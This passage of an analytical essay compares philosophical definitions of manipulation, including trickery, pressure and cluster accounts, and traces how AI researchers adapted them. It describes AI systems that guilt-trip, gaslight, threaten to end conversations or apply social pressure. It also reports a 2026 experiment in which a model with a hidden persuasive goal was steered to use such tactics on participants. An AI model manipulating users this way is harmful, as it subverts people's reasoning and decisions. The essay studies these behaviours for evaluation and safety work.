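The problem is the third premise, which assumes that any pressure strong enough to change what it is rational to do is also strong enough to coerce. That isn't so when the options were nearly equal to begin with. Suppose the nagging teenager's parent thinks that waiting a year to buy the phone is worth about £30 to her, taking into account its price and everything else except the nagging. A month of quiet dinners is worth £100 to her. The nagging makes buying the phone her best option by £70, and she buys it for that reason. She hasn't acted against her own judgement, and nobody has coerced her, since plenty of reasonable parents sit through a month of nagging.

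A defender of the Mistake Account must either find some other mistake or deny that the teenager manipulated the parent. There is often another mistake. A parent who gives in may forget that she is teaching her child that nagging works, or a bad evening may lead her to overestimate what peace is worth. But the example can easily be changed to remove these mistakes. The teenager could be leaving home at the end of the month, and the parent could have calmly thought over what peace is worth while at work.

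Cohen takes a similar case from Barnhill. Your partner wants to go on a family camping trip, and you don't. While you are discussing it, your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You judge correctly that going is now better than disappointing them. Cohen says this is plainly manipulation by pressure, even though you understand exactly what is happening and your decision is rational, "even wise".

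Noggle could deny that these are cases of manipulation. The parent has made a deal, and the teenager may have behaved badly by making her give something up for quiet she should have had anyway, but bad behaviour needn't be manipulative. This position is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that if two parents gave in after identical months of nagging, only the one who valued quiet less would have been manipulated.

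A better answer may be that the partner and the teenager engaged in situational manipulation, because they changed which option was best for someone else. Noggle already has this category, and the camping trip fits it. But if he uses it here, the Mistake Account explains only psychological manipulation, and some pressure belongs to a second kind that doesn't work through mistakes. He would then be close to defining manipulation as trickery or pressure, which he was trying to avoid.

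Another of Cohen's counterexamples is weaker. A man who has trouble making final decisions is dithering between two options, one of which is obviously better for him. A friend, worried that he will miss his chance, rushes and prods him until he shouts that he'll take the better one. Cohen says this is manipulation without a mistake, since the man chose the better option. But the friend deliberately made him anxious and irritated, and if he was more anxious than the situation warranted, he had a faulty emotion, which Noggle's account of trickery would cover.

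Cohen also doubts that giving in to disproportionate pressure is always a mistake. He argues that social life requires people to be somewhat swayable, including having a healthy suspicion that others may see something they can't explain at the moment. Someone who lets an insistent friend drag her away from her desk for an adventure may be acting against her own judgement, and it may be good that she can. Noggle could reply that she has still made a mistake by her own standards. That saves the argument, but calling her choice a "mistake" is then a much weaker criticism than it is in Othello's case.

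In the encyclopedia entry, Noggle writes that it "remains to be seen" whether the claim about akrasia will prove convincing, and he refers readers to Cohen's criticisms. Noggle and Cohen have also responded to each other's views in a debate in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

### Giving up on a definition

Cohen concludes from these difficulties, and from similar ones with other theories, that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word is associated with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen develops this into the view that manipulation is a cluster concept. On this view, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest cases, with no sharp boundary.

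He thinks a metaphor unites the cluster. Seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism, which he calls "mechanification". The metaphor is more apt when the influencer intends to work on the target this way, gets into the target's head, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, hides what is going on, produces effects the target doesn't want, or departs from what people would expect in the situation.

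On Cohen's view, the parent who buys the phone for the sake of peace is a borderline case. The teenager is wearing down the parent's patience, but he hides nothing, and nagging is roughly what parents expect of teenagers. If she had given in against her own judgement, he would have exploited a greater vulnerability, and the case would more clearly be manipulation. The view can therefore say that akrasia makes pressure more manipulative without requiring it in every case. This seems closer to how people talk about nagging than a flat yes or no.

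The disadvantage of Cohen's view is that it gives little help to people who disagree about a case. If one person thinks the teenager is manipulating his mother and another thinks he is just bargaining hard, Cohen can list the features each has noticed, but he has no rule for weighing them against each other. He accepts that people need some practical grasp of manipulation before a list of criteria is much use to them.

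## How AI researchers adapted these accounts

Researchers testing whether a chatbot manipulates people need a definition that specifies what to look for, but philosophers have not agreed on one. Three papers published between 2021 and 2024 drew on the trickery and pressure accounts to supply such a definition. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind based a large experiment on this work.

### Three causes and no intention

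In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind considered AI systems that act only by producing text. They worried that a designer might accidentally reward a system for slightly the wrong thing, and that it would learn to deceive or manipulate people as a result. To illustrate manipulation, they adapted the encyclopedia's list of Irving's tactics to a language agent that guilt-trips a human, gaslights them, or threatens to stop interacting with them.

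They then went through the bypassing-reason view, the trickery accounts of Noggle and Barnhill, and the pressure account. They noted problems with each and used all three. On their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if:

1. a person registers something from the agent;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the agent; and
3. the person responds this way because
   - the communication bypassed their rational deliberation, or
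   - they adopted a faulty mental state, or
   - they were under pressure, since the agent would impose a cost if they didn't do as it said.

Joining the causes with "or" follows Rudinow but does not explain why they belong together. That omission matters less to someone designing a safety test, who mainly wants to avoid missing any manipulation.

Kenton and colleagues drop Barnhill's clause about self-interest, saying they would rather know about these kinds of influence even when the influence is good for the person. They do require a benefit to the agent, which they suggest one could measure by the reward or loss used to train it. This requirement is meant to pick out manipulation that training encourages and leave out random errors.

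They also dropped the requirement of intention, citing Baron in support, though her reckless manipulator still aims to get someone to do something. Without intention, it is hard to judge a mental state by the influencer's own standards, as Noggle did in 1996. If a system has no views about how guilty people ought to feel, somebody else has to decide whether the guilt it caused was warranted.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition covers a joke that briefly makes people believe something false, a story that plays on the emotions, and perhaps any entertainment with a plot twist. They suggest that some of these might not count if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment, but concede that the definition may be too wide. Klenk (2024) argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that if too many things count as manipulation, designers who try to avoid it will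 face too many requirements.

The definition may also not cover the paper's own peer-pressure example, in which the agent suggests that the human's friends would disapprove. The third cause requires a cost *from the agent*, but this cost comes from the friends. If the friends really would disapprove, the human needn't have a faulty belief either.

### Four axes

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, did not settle on a definition. They described four features, or axes, that a definition could use:

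- Incentives: a system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. A recommender system, which chooses what to show people, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable.
- Intent: a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want.
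- Harm: on one proposal they discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

A system can have an incentive to manipulate without intending to. It may never learn to act on the incentive, or it may produce a manipulative message once while trying actions at random. Carroll and colleagues also think that Kenton and colleagues relied too heavily on the training objective. A language model may produce guilt trips because the text it learned to imitate contains many of them, whether or not it gains anything when they work.

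The philosophers' accounts fit these axes badly. Carroll and colleagues put Noggle's description of pressure under incentives, apparently because someone who presses another person wants something from them, but a liar usually wants something too. Pressure is distinguished by the burden it puts on the target, which Carroll and colleagues mention under a different axis, harm, when they discuss Kenton and colleagues' definition. They put trickery under covertness. That fits Iago, but Hansel sulked in full view of Gretel, and Noggle denied that manipulation has to be hidden.

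Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. People who know that something is influencing them are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't.

Suppose a companion app tells a user who is about to log off that it will be lonely without her. She sees what it is doing, resents it, and stays for another half hour. By this rule the app has coerced her. Yet the same paper uses Allen Wood's definition of coercion, which is leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and she could easily have logged off. Under that definition, the guilt trip is neither coercion nor, because it is open, manipulation, and it is hardly rational persuasion. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as manipulation even though they are hard not to notice.

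The classification matters in practice because Carroll and colleagues recommend transparency to reduce the risk of manipulation. Transparency would help people whom a recommender system is steering without their knowledge, but it would do little for the user of the companion app, who already understands what is happening.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) returned to a single definition in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Their colleagues included Kenton and Everitt from the 2021 paper and Daniel Susser, who had defended the hidden-influence view. The paper calls an AI output manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to get users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour; it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information;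 and it is likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of users' decision-making.

The paper's own definition drops faulty mental states, pressure and the benefit to the agent. It also omits intention and covertness, although the paper introduces manipulation with a definition from Susser and his co-authors that includes both. The paper still contrasts covert manipulation with overt coercion in one footnote, and acknowledges in another that Klenk has offered counterexamples to the covertness requirement.

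However, pressure reappears in the paper's list of mechanisms by which AI systems persuade. One of the list's six groups, "manipulative strategies", includes threats, social pressure and appeals to guilt, alongside gaslighting and scapegoating. The example of a threat, taken from Kenton and colleagues, is a system that ends the conversation unless the user complies. Since an AI system can't belong to anyone's peer group, El-Sayed and colleagues replaced peer pressure with "social conformity pressure", in which a system might say that the user's friends, or most of society, would disapprove. The list doesn't include nagging, but they describe it as incomplete.

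Probably not all of these strategies meet the definition. A system that truthfully says it will end the conversation misrepresents nothing, and it need not exploit a bias if the user has good reason to want to continue. El-Sayed and colleagues say that manipulative strategies mainly aim to bypass rational decision-making, but a user may weigh such a threat carefully and then give in. The list fits what people ordinarily call manipulation better than the definition does.

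The paper's more lasting contribution is its distinction between process harm, which is having one's reasoning subverted, and outcome harm, which comes from what one ends up believing or doing. Rational persuasion can cause only outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. On this view, manipulation always involves process harm, even if the outcome is good.

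El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also say there is wide agreement that the process is harmful. But not all philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy. The encyclopedia entry discusses Sarah Buss's argument that manipulation leaves its targets to make their own choices, and that much of it, including a good deal of romantic courtship, is benign.

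### Counting cues and measuring effects

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned process harm and outcome harm into measurements. They describe manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening someone's capacity to reason, which induces what Noggle calls a "faulty mental state". They cite Barnhill for the idea that the target's self-interest matters, but where she uses it to help decide whether an influence is manipulation, they use it to decide whether manipulation that changed someone's mind also caused outcome harm. They also drop her word "typically" and ask whether the change was bad for this particular person. If Irving lies to Tonya to keep her away from an abusive partner, he causes process harm but, if all goes well, no outcome harm, which is close to Noggle's own view of the case.

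The experiment comprised nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. Some then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit" condition, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had chances to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

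Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's *propensity* to manipulate by counting eight kinds of manipulative cue in its messages, including appeals to guilt and fear, social conformity pressure and false urgency. Threats were on the 2024 list but are not among the eight. They measured *efficacy* by how often people changed their views or acted as the model wanted, compared with people who had read the cards.

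They counted cues only in the conversations about public policy. With explicit steering, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% when nobody had asked for any. If cues changed people's minds, participants in the explicitly steered conversations should have changed theirs much more often than the others. The table shows how many participants who initially opposed the position presented by the model or the cards came to support it, calculated from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

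| Topic | Cards | Model, non-explicit steering | Model, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, more than three times as many messages contained a cue under explicit steering, but the shares of people who changed sides, 49% and 46%, did not differ significantly. Petition signing was also similar, at 40% and 39%, compared with 34% for the cards. On finance, too, the shares who changed sides did not differ significantly. Explicit steering did make a difference on health, where the model without it did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging. Participants found it more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics.

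Individual cues were not consistently linked to success either. People were less likely to come to agree with the model if their conversations included appeals to guilt or fear, and more likely if it maligned some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. The researchers randomly assigned people to a kind of steering, not to particular cues, so the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it.

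A simpler explanation for the weak link is that the efficacy measure also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy." They also cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information in a model's answers was a main source of its persuasiveness. If facts caused most of the changes of mind here, adding guilt trips might make little difference. The experiment recorded only that people's views had changed. To apply the trickery account, one would also have to know whether the new views were faulty or held for bad reasons.

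The cue counts are uncertain too, since another language model did the counting. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set that included many borderline ones. When experts labelled a small sample of the harder messages, their agreement with the model was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly worse than chance.

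Some of this disagreement may come from the definitions of the cues. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, which matches Noggle's ideal that emotions should be appropriate. But an appeal to guilt counts if it makes someone feel they have acted badly, whether or not they have. One of the American policies would require people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to work, study or volunteer. If the model told a supporter that the policy would leave chronically ill people without care, a judge could reasonably mark this as an appeal to guilt, even though it might also be a relevant moral reason to oppose the policy.

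A cue can also occur without process harm. A participant who recognises a guilt trip and ignores it has not had her reasoning subverted. Counting cues therefore measures attempts, which are enough for manipulation in Noggle's 1996 sense but not in Barnhill's.

### Manipulation that nobody meant

Akbulut and colleagues say that manipulation is deliberate, but neither of their measurements tests for intent. When the model was explicitly steered, one can trace the intention to the people who wrote the instructions, but the model also produced guilt trips that nobody had asked for when it was not explicitly steered.

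The 2026 encyclopedia entry describes a case involving even less intention, in which an algorithm tries out different content, notifications and page designs and keeps whatever makes people buy more or stay longer. It may well end up using tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Noggle expects many people to dislike both of the answers he considers: that manipulation never requires intention, or that it does and so the algorithm manipulates nobody. Others have suggested that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like".

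Klenk's answer draws on his view that manipulators are distinguished by their indifference to whether their methods show people any reasons. He used to call this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he dropped the word because it made manipulators sound lazy, when many plan with great care. In a Cardiff University blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, he argues for starting from influence that is not accidental but need not be intended. This lets him treat people, recommender systems and generative AI in the same way.

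One of Klenk's examples is a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". On Noggle's 1996 account, one would have to ask whether the assistant thinks her shame is excessive, and that question may have no answer. On Klenk's account, one can ask why the system produces messages like this. If its designers trained it only to reduce takeaway orders, and shaming people works, then the system manipulates her, because it would send the message whether or not it showed her a reason to eat differently. This is true even though she can see what the system is doing, and regardless of whether shame works on her by trickery or by pressure.

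This seems the most useful answer for AI systems, because it is easier to find out what a system was trained to do than what, if anything, it intends. But the account is very broad. An online shop's software may make a button green because more people click on green buttons, without regard to whether the colour gives them a reason to buy anything. Few people would call that manipulation. Another problem is that a system can send a good message for the wrong reason. Suppose an app trained only to get people to open it reminds a user, truthfully, that her prescription runs out tomorrow. The app would have sent a useless message if that had worked better, so it seems to be manipulating her, even though it has given her an excellent reason to act.

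The encyclopedia entry suggests a related possibility, that an algorithm is manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing users in manipulative ways. This fits Carroll and colleagues' insistence that designers remain responsible for systems that behave unpredictably, and it attributes the negligence to people, who can certainly be negligent. But on this view, if two companies' assistants sent the same shaming message, only the one whose designers had been careless would be manipulating anyone.
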